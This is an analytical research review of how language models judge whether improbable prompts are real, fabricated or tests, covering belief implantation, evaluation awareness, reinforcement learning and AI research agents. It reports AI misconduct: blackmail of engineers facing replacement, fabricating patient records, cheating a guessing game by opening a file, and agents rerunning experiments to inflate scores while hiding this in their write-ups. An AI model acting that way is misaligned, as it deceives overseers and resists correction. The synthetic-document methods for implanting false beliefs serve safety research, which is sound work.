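St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They showed each model two answers to the same prompt, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. In a separate test they asked which was better. The two sets of results were closely related (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of text). Models nearly always identified their own answer when the other came from a much weaker model,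 but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. They seem to have been picking the better answer. Some could probably also recognise their own work, because most still did better than chance after adjusting for differences in strength.

In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models read 1,000 texts of about 500 words and chose which of the ten had written each one. Their accuracy was about what guessing would give. They named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, although these had written only 40% of the texts, and their written reasoning often associated good writing with those families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out because it reasoned that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model may therefore have outdated beliefs about which AIs exist and what they can do, and it could credit humans with work that only a recent AI could have done.

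In both experiments, models used quality as evidence of authorship, which supports the first step of the argument. But the models could choose only among AIs, so the experiments could not show whether better work makes a model less likely to infer a human author.

Studies of creative writing give conflicting evidence on whether models would attribute excellent text to an AI. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most of 11 dimensions, while an AI judge strongly favored the AI stories without seeing any labels. If models attribute text they consider better to AIs, they should attribute these stories to AIs too. However, AI judges in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) showed no such preference between unlabeled literary passages, choosing the AI's version 49.5% of the time. They chose it 41.0%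 of the time when a label correctly credited "an award-winning AI", and 60.6% of the time when the label credited a human. These judges expected better writing from humans, so an excellent passage should make them more confident that the author was human, just as an excellent chess game in 1990 would have suggested human players.

### Does text about misaligned AI change the character a model adopts?

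The argument also depends on what sort of AI a model expects an AI author to be, and there is better evidence on this point. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

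| Training text | Scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had a small effect. Good examples had a much larger effect, and only theirs spread to other scenarios. After further training as assistants, the model with bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time against 34%.

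This fits the persona selection model. Based on that model, Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive AI characters to training data. Anthropic has given a similar explanation for its own models' behavior. Euronews (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers in tests when told it could be replaced. Anthropic believes the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says that later models, which it trained differently, never resorted to blackmail. This is the company's interpretation, though, not a controlled comparison like Tice and colleagues'.

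Adding good examples to the training data resembles the remedy of describing a world with safer AIs, but it doesn't make the prompt any less probable. It also reduced ability only slightly, since Tice and colleagues found that average scores on seven tests fell by at most four percentage points.

These results don't measure the floor. Tice and colleagues told their models that they were AIs, whereas the floor concerns a hidden author that the model infers from the improbability of a request. Their scenarios were also simple choices between two actions, so we can't tell from a 45% rate of misaligned choices whether m is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

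Hubinger and colleagues also propose a better test, which is to tell a model that someone has produced a very advanced technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, and see whether it credits humans or AIs. Researchers could repeat this with achievements that are less and less likely to have come from humans, and ask separately about honest and malign AIs. If there is a floor, the model should at some point begin to rate malign AIs as more likely than all the other authors. But a pure text predictor names an author by predicting what such a document would contain, and a successful deceiver would credit somebody else in its document.

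## When the model decides the request is a test or a fabrication

Fiction, error and deception are possible explanations for who wrote a text and why. An improbable request may also be invented. If a prompt reports that a fusion power plant opened last week, perhaps one did, or perhaps somebody made up the report to see what the model would write next.

### The observation as a prompt

In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues predicted that the less likely an observation was, the more a model would lean towards explaining it as a test or a fabrication. Training data contains prompts that people have given to models, so a good predictor will have learned that such texts exist.

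Suppose, for illustration, that one text in 1,000 is a made-up prompt, and that a report of higher parking fees appears in one in 100,000 texts, whether real or made-up. A model that sees this report should be 99.9% sure that it is real. A report of a working fusion plant might appear in only one real text in a billion but in one made-up prompt in 10,000, because people write prompts about things they would like to know. A model that sees that report should be about 99% sure that it is made up.

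A pure text predictor that concluded a request was a test or a fabrication might write what the user would have typed next instead of answering. Fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the user of a fine-tuned model still has to type a question.

One remedy is to keep the model from detecting that the prompt is fake, for example by having a second AI reject any prompt it can distinguish from a real document. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. A real document from the future might contain the prime factors of a number that nobody can factor today. The user can't supply those factors, and omitting them might reveal that the prompt is fake. The other remedy is a model that detects that its input is a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the contents were real. Hubinger and colleagues thought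 this plausible, and expected AI companies to work on it anyway because a model that only extends prompts is of little use.

Today's assistants answer questions instead of adding to them. Nearly everything an assistant receives is a prompt, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the prompt describes something real, and the same arithmetic applies to that question.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered a more extreme version, where the model suspects that all its data comes from a simulation. A lucky result from a random number generator could prompt this suspicion, because lucky results are easy to arrange in a simulation. The model might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will step in and change the world. A simulation could contain anything a prompt describes, so the probability the model assigns to being in one limits how improbable a request can safely be, as the probability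 of malign AI does. The problem would not arise if the model assumed that one particular physical process had collected its data, but Hubinger and colleagues didn't know how to ensure that it would.

### False facts in four grades of plausibility

The prediction depends on how improbable a claim must be before a model stops accepting evidence for it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this threshold. It tests whether researchers can make a model believe something false, using 24 false facts graded by plausibility.

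For each fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. An AI then wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried putting the fact in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. A third method, which edits the model's weights directly, worked poorly throughout.

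They measured belief in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? One false fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a challenge? Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
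- **Internal representation.** Do the model's activations for the fact look like those for true statements? Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones.

The table shows the fine-tuning results. The probes in the last column come from a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and were trained specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods.

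| Grade | Example | Belief under challenge | Could probes pick it out as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Generally held | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Generally held | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally held | Yes |
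| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weak for some facts | Yes |

The first row is less impressive than it looks. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, and each false fact was that the event had not happened, so the original model often leaned towards the false version already.

Whether models treated the egregiously false facts as true depended on the task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated the law.

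A more direct measure of improbability is the probability the model gave to the false answer before fine-tuning. This predicted most measures of belief fairly well, with an r² of about 0.6. Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. With only 24 facts the fit is rough, but it supports the idea that a model is less likely to adopt a claim to which it initially gave a low probability.

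Improbable facts also needed more evidence. Belief in most facts was established with somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in the egregious ones kept growing with more. Varied documents also helped with egregious facts. Belief in one fell from 80% to 50% when Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones for the same amount of training.

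The model given the facts in its prompt used them in its tasks almost as readily as the model fine-tuned on them, but often dropped them when challenged. That looks more like playing along than belief, which matters because users make most of their improbable requests through prompts.

### Labelling the evidence as false

A careful reader who was told that a document was false would give it no weight as evidence. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models do the same by starting every training document with a statement that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. They also tried a longer version that listed the false parts, and another that labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

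The labels weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily noticed the label and recognised the documents as false. Belief was also about the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none, and it didn't fall when the model had first learned about the technique from 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post.

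This is a problem for the view that models treat improbable input as a Bayesian would. A model can evidently recognise a fabrication when asked and still fail to discount it during training. The label seems to have made a difference only where the model already had strong reasons to reject the claim.

An instruction to pretend was much better at preventing belief. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by stating that certain facts were false and telling the model to act as if they were true. When they removed this opening for the test, the model didn't believe even the plausible facts. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. The same instruction above a document, instead of a conversation, reduced belief but didn't eliminate it.

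The order to pretend explains away the false assertions, as with the Spanish answers in Tan and colleagues' experiment. A label only marks the text as false and gives the assistant no reason to repeat it.

### False facts in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Researchers could then tell it, for example, that it was not being tested.

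Sutradhar and Roger began with an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B. When it went along with a false fact in the tag, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They count this as a failure because, by their definition, a model believes a fact only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time.

They then fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact in the tag above it. On facts not seen in training, the rate rose to 65% after 100 training facts and 86% after 10,000. So the improbability of the facts did not alone determine how much the model relied on its prompt. The text after the tag had always agreed with it in training, and the model learned to rely on the tag. A model could learn in the same way to rely on source labels from its developers, like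 those proposed for separating fact from fiction, whether or not a particular label is true. The 86% figure may be too high, since the same AI generated the training facts and the test facts. The rate was lower on facts from two public datasets.

Events after the end of the training data were among the easiest facts for Slocum and colleagues to implant, but here they were among the hardest. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no other information about these events, so it attributes the claims to the prompt. When a user questioned the answer and said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model's belief was weakest for these events and for the egregious facts. A claim can therefore stand out as coming from the prompt either because it contradicts what the model learned in training or because the model has no other source for it.

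A model could also learn to hide its doubts. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when it processed a false fact in the tag. In the fine-tuned model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This is some evidence that the model had stopped classifying the facts as false, although the lens could miss doubts that take another form.

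Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that the result is harder to trust because the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief.

### Gemini and the date

Deployed models have also mistaken real evidence for fabrication. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and according to BusinessGhana, it denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, Gemini accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and pointed out what it called "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on its search tool. Once he did, Gemini found the same news, accepted the date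 and apologised.

Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because Karpathy had supplied all the evidence himself, and someone who would fake one article could fake several. The search tool gave Gemini a source he didn't control, so its results were much harder to explain as a trick.

Gemini's main mistake was treating a date in 2025 as improbable when it should have expected one. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people go on using them for longer still, so nearly every conversation takes place at a date the data doesn't cover. Gemini also found signs of forgery in real material, apparently because it was already treating the material as suspect.

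An earlier model explained the date differently. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes how the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's machine. The date seemed improbable in the same way, but this time the model assumed an honest error.

Search results don't always remove a model's doubt. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, collects examples of Gemini 3.0 Pro's displayed reasoning when it had search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model wrote that news from 2026 "screams alternate reality or satire", then gave the right name. For a question about the vice president, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that it was being tested on how it handled such material. It still planned to answer as if they described current reality.

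The post says that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though it put a lot of effort into working out what sort of hypothetical it was in. These examples come from one user, so they don't establish how common the behaviour was, but they do show that a model can describe real information as fake and still use it correctly.

### Puzzles, simulations and traps

The opposite mistake is to treat an artificial scenario as real. Researchers who test models for bad behaviour often hope for this, because they worry that a model which recognises a test will behave better than it otherwise would. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that Gemini often behaved badly even when its reasoning clearly described the scenario as contrived.

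The team used three sets of scenarios. The first had 40 workplace tasks in which a goal conflicted with ethics. In one task, a clinic needed complete patient records to pass an audit, but some of the data was missing and the model could invent it. In the second set, the model had to guess a secret number that it could also find by opening a file. In the third, an AI at a fictional company learned that an executive was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair, which gave it the means to blackmail him.

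A second model judged whether Gemini had acted unethically and whether its reasoning showed clear awareness that the scenario was artificial. Unethical behaviour was hardly less common in the runs with clear awareness than overall. The difference lay in what Gemini took the scenario to be:

- When it suspected a trap, such as an attempt to lure it into breaking a safety rule, it avoided unethical actions.
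- When it thought that someone was testing its ethics, it took fewer of them than usual.
- When it saw a puzzle or a test of ability, it took more.
- When it saw a simulation or role-play without real consequences, it also took more.

Gemini did not always settle on one interpretation. In one run it called the scenario a classic AI ethics test, raised the possibility of an ethical trap, and then manipulated the data anyway, writing "Oh my god, this is an incredibly clever puzzle!"

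The number game is close to an improbable request, because an honest player will usually fail. The model has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024. After each wrong guess it gets a hint to go higher or lower, but 30% of the hints are false. Each hint therefore carries at most about 0.12 bits of information. Fifteen hints carry less than 2 bits, and finding one number among 1,024 takes 10. A model that expects tasks to have solutions could reasonably infer that there must be a trick, and the one it finds is reading the file. But the instructions forbade cheating, and one version explicitly allowed the model to give up. Gemini cheated somewhat less often in that version, but still frequently.

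Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in all three sets of scenarios, so an artificial setting doesn't have this effect on every model. The DeepMind team also cites Anthropic's evidence that Claude Opus misbehaves less when it says it is in a test, and more when researchers suppress that awareness. The direction of the effect depends on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test. Results from artificial scenarios may therefore overstate or understate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

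### Saying that a scene is unreal and acting on it

The DeepMind team finds it plausible that Gemini misbehaved because it thought it was solving a puzzle, but says it has no direct causal evidence. There are at least two other possible explanations. A strong habit of completing tasks could lead a model both to describe a scenario as a puzzle and to take the forbidden shortcut. Or the model could settle on the action first and then describe the scenario in a way that excuses it.

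The team doubts that the puzzle talk is an excuse, because tests usually grade a model on its actions, so it gains nothing by giving a good reason in its private reasoning. That is a fair reply to the idea that Gemini was planning to fool researchers, but it doesn't rule out ordinary rationalisation, which can happen without anyone to persuade. Some of the link between seeing a puzzle and cheating could also come from differences between the scenarios. The instructions for the number game describe it as a measure of reasoning ability, so Gemini was right to call it a test of ability, and the game also offers an easy way to cheat.

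To find out whether a belief causes an action, one has to change the belief and keep everything else the same. The simplest way to do this would be to replay a scenario in which a model misbehaved, but tell it that the people affected are real. If it misbehaved only because it thought they were imaginary, it should now stop.

If the model carried on after being told that the people are real, that would count against the excuse, but not decisively. A model that suspected a test might not believe the statement, since anyone designing a fake scenario could include it. The researchers would then have changed the prompt without changing the model's belief. Better behavior would be ambiguous too, because the model might take the statement as a hint that someone was testing its ethics.

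A stronger experiment would check that the belief had changed before measuring the behaviour. Researchers could use training to implant the belief that the people in a scenario are real, confirm it with questions that don't mention the test, and then count how often the model misbehaves. Sutradhar and Roger made a first attempt to use their method in alignment tests, but it gave no benefit with the small model they studied, which often acted as if it believed ordinary test prompts anyway. The experiment therefore needs a model that is already suspicious of such prompts.

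## Whether the argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the arguments so far start from a model that predicts human text. But developers now train models further on huge numbers of tasks and reward them for succeeding, so an output that is very rare in human writing may be routine for the model. Chess programs, for example, routinely play games that no human could. If the same is true of proofs, a request for an extraordinary proof need not lead the model to write like a novelist, a crank or a deceiver.

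The most serious objection to applying the argument to current models is probably that they don't infer who wrote a text and why, and that training has moved the base distribution away from human writing.

### Hidden causes

Hubinger and colleagues listed several things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, and never claimed that it contains a network of hidden causes. A collection of heuristics might have no mechanism for comparing how likely a text is to come from a novelist or an engineer.

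Much of the argument still holds for models trained by reinforcement learning. If fakes that pass a judge are fifty times as common in a model's output as genuine successes, a passing output is a fake 98% of the time, whatever goes on inside the model. Hidden causes matter more for predicting how these proportions change with a new prompt, and in that case models do not reliably follow Bayesian inference. For instance, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained could identify a document as labelled false and still come to treat its claims as true.

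*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian answer. In its puzzle game, a player faces a locked chest with a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. One failure of the key raises the probability of a changed lock from 5% to 21%, and a second raises it to 57%. Small language models trained from scratch on 9 million games gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

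The match is very close, but the games came from a scripted player who switched to the hammer with exactly the Bayesian probability. The models may have copied how often that player switched without inferring anything about locks. Copying is enough for the argument about text predictors, because a model that copies the frequencies of human text will also copy how often people write fiction and make mistakes.

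### What training changes

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for getting out of the room. After one failure, when trying the key again is still the better choice, the probability of using the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when the hammer is the better choice, it rose from 56% to 77%. The models no longer reproduced the frequencies in their training text because the reward depended on getting out, not on matching those frequencies.

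Training therefore does move the base distribution, and the effect can be large. Suppose training raises a model's rate of genuine success on some kind of problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, while the judge still accepts 1 in 1,000 of the failures. An output that passes is then genuine 99.9% of the time instead of 50%. Bayes' rule still applies, but a request that was at the crossover point before training is now far from it.

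Training did not help when success was too rare to begin with. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the switch to the hammer less common in the original games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, the models did not learn it in any of 90 runs. Training cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the hammer hardly ever did.

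In this kind of training, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. Whether a run learned to switch therefore depended mainly on the expected number of groups with at least one success using the hammer, which the researchers could calculate beforehand. A run had about a 10% chance of learning to switch when this number was 10, a 50% chance when it was 35 and a 90% chance when it was 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

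If the same threshold applied to a problem that a model solves once in a million attempts, the model would need about 35 million attempts, in groups of eight, for an even chance of learning it. This is only an illustration, since the largest model in these experiments had 85 million parameters and played a toy game. The estimate also does not account for transfer between problems. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned from other obstacles to switch after a failure. A model might similarly learn the skills it needs for a problem it has never solved by training on problems it can solve.

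### Does training add abilities?

Researchers have disputed whether this happens in real language models since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it does not. The debate uses a measure called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is

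1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a model might solve problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time before training, then 90% and 0% of the time after it. Average pass@1 would rise from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 would fall from 96% to 50%.

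Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate for a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% on the problems used in training, but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

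A base model might also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its answers to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one line of reasoning was sound. They concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more common. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new solutions.

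Later experiments with small open models have often given similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, so they are a poor test of whether training can add rare abilities.

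*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose a model has two strategies, one of which solves 60% of problems and the other the remaining 40%, and it uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. If training makes it use the better strategy 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 58%, but pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 86%. Any further gain on the first group of problems reduces success on the second. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't cover training that produces a new one. Even with a fixed list, training can improve results without any loss if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

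Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. A problem that the model solves on one attempt in eight already has a pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on it can hardly raise that figure, but can make the model worse at other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

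They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though the model lost a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (Their reward also penalises wrong attempts, so a problem can teach the model something without a success.)

Whether a model gains more solvable problems than it loses depends on the training method. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning let a small model solve 5.4% of problems that it previously couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but it lost 6.3%. With a modified method, the model gained 6.3% and lost only 2.8%. These are averages over five tests, three of which have only 30 problems each, so the differences may amount to a few problems.

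Pass@k results can't establish whether reinforcement learning gave a model new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that looks newly solvable after training may be one the model could already solve, but rarely. This distinction matters less for improbable requests than participants in the debate suggest, because a developer who raises the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in two makes genuine outputs far more common, whether or not the ability is new.

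*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models can learn beyond what the base model's pass@k would suggest when rewards are more informative, giving credit for getting closer to a target text instead of only for reproducing it exactly. But measuring the distance to a target requires knowing the target, and nobody knows the proof of an open conjecture. Rewarding a model for proving intermediate steps would likewise require knowing which steps lead to the proof.

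By late 2026, the evidence suggested that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. The model also loses some of its rarest successes and probably gains a few new ones. But the experiments behind this evidence used small models and short training runs, and the models that solved famous open problems in 2026 were far more capable.

### Open problems solved in 2026

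In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, there were rumors about where the proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

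In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Aaronson gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential. Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, on his blog Computational Complexity, that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm with no human input.

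We would not expect a plain predictor of human text to produce these results. Many papers assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a predictor should assign a high probability to errors in a paper that claims to refute it. But two companies' models found refutations in the same month, which suggests such a result was no longer very improbable for the best models.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. It responded to a very improbable request with real progress on an easier problem, rather than a made-up story or a fake proof. This is a single case that the company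 chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often other attempts ended in a convincing but wrong proof.

On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim such proofs every year and that almost all are wrong. The next day, a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the proof establishes the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Two of the programs that checked the proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false one.

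### What produced these results

An exact check can't have produced these proofs by itself, because it only rejects bad ones, but it is still essential for identifying which outputs are genuine. In the tests on Erdős's problems, all five AIs had the same proof checker and budget, but only GPT-6 Astra settled any. The difference must come from the AIs, though it could reflect their size and original training data as well as reinforcement learning.

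Search can turn a modest ability into a new result when each attempt gets an automatic score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs and then builds on the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems, and that it slightly improved the best known solution for 23 and equalled it for 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, noted that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results.

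Prompts still make a difference. Gómez-Serrano said that AlphaEvolve seemed to work better with encouragement such as "You can do this", though the team doesn't know why. Perhaps encouraging words precede better work in the training text, or make the model try for longer. But encouragement can't produce a proof that has almost no probability under any prompt, and in August the direct request for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't work.

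*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he also contributed by steering the search. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to one where he could hope to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that human guidance isn't always necessary.

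Prompting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results, which probably needed both a very capable model and a great deal of search. Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed would require testing a model before and after that training with the same problems, checker and budget.

These successes also don't show that fakes have become rare, because a model may have produced many wrong proofs before the one that passed the check. In the second batch of First Proof, where no proof checker had filtered the solutions, referees passed fewer than half of them. Both genuine and wrong proofs had therefore become common by mid-2026.

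### Research without an exact check

Results in AI research often can't be checked exactly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. In that method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

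Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain over an existing method. After adjusting for slower training and leaving out parts beyond the task's scope, this came to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. (The full report of the same name, by Owen (2026), puts it at 2%.)

Both models reran almost identical training runs so that random variation would make their methods look better. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. The models' transcripts showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

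This looks like the predicted pattern, because the models could not do the task and submitted something that appeared to do it. But their failure to find a good method doesn't need a special explanation. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper also fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, and Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. The answer was no longer improbable for these models, so they apparently lacked the skill to make it work.

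Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention that Fable 5 may also have done poorly because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In their own study, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each and $3,000 of model use, and then asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results.

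The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering and started with sensible hypotheses. But they dropped the hypotheses after small, weak experiments and wrote up negative results, leaving more than half of their budgets for model use unspent. One agent tried a few signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

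The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the agents, which began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The flaws in the agents' papers were easy to see, so lack of skill explains them better than the argument about rivals does. The agents' sweeping negative conclusion was an honest error, though the setup may have encouraged it by requiring a paper and giving them no way to decline.

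GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with it, Sol again failed to answer the question, but it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In the Epoch AI test, it inflated its score and hid the reruns. A plausible reason it was honest about one failure and misleading about the other is that the Epoch AI task set a numerical score to beat, which reruns could raise, while the other task required a paper that would satisfy reviewers. This is only a hypothesis, because there were so few runs and the studies used different software. If it is right, Sol failed because it lacked skill, and how its work was judged influenced what it submitted instead.

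Newer models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work in November 2026, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality would allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning, as exact checks do in mathematics. Their AI reviewer hasn't been shown to be such a judge. It rejected every draft of two bad papers but never saw a good paper, so it may reject everything. A reviewer that did so would have a false-pass rate of zero, but a model couldn't learn from it what good research looks like, because no attempt would earn a reward.
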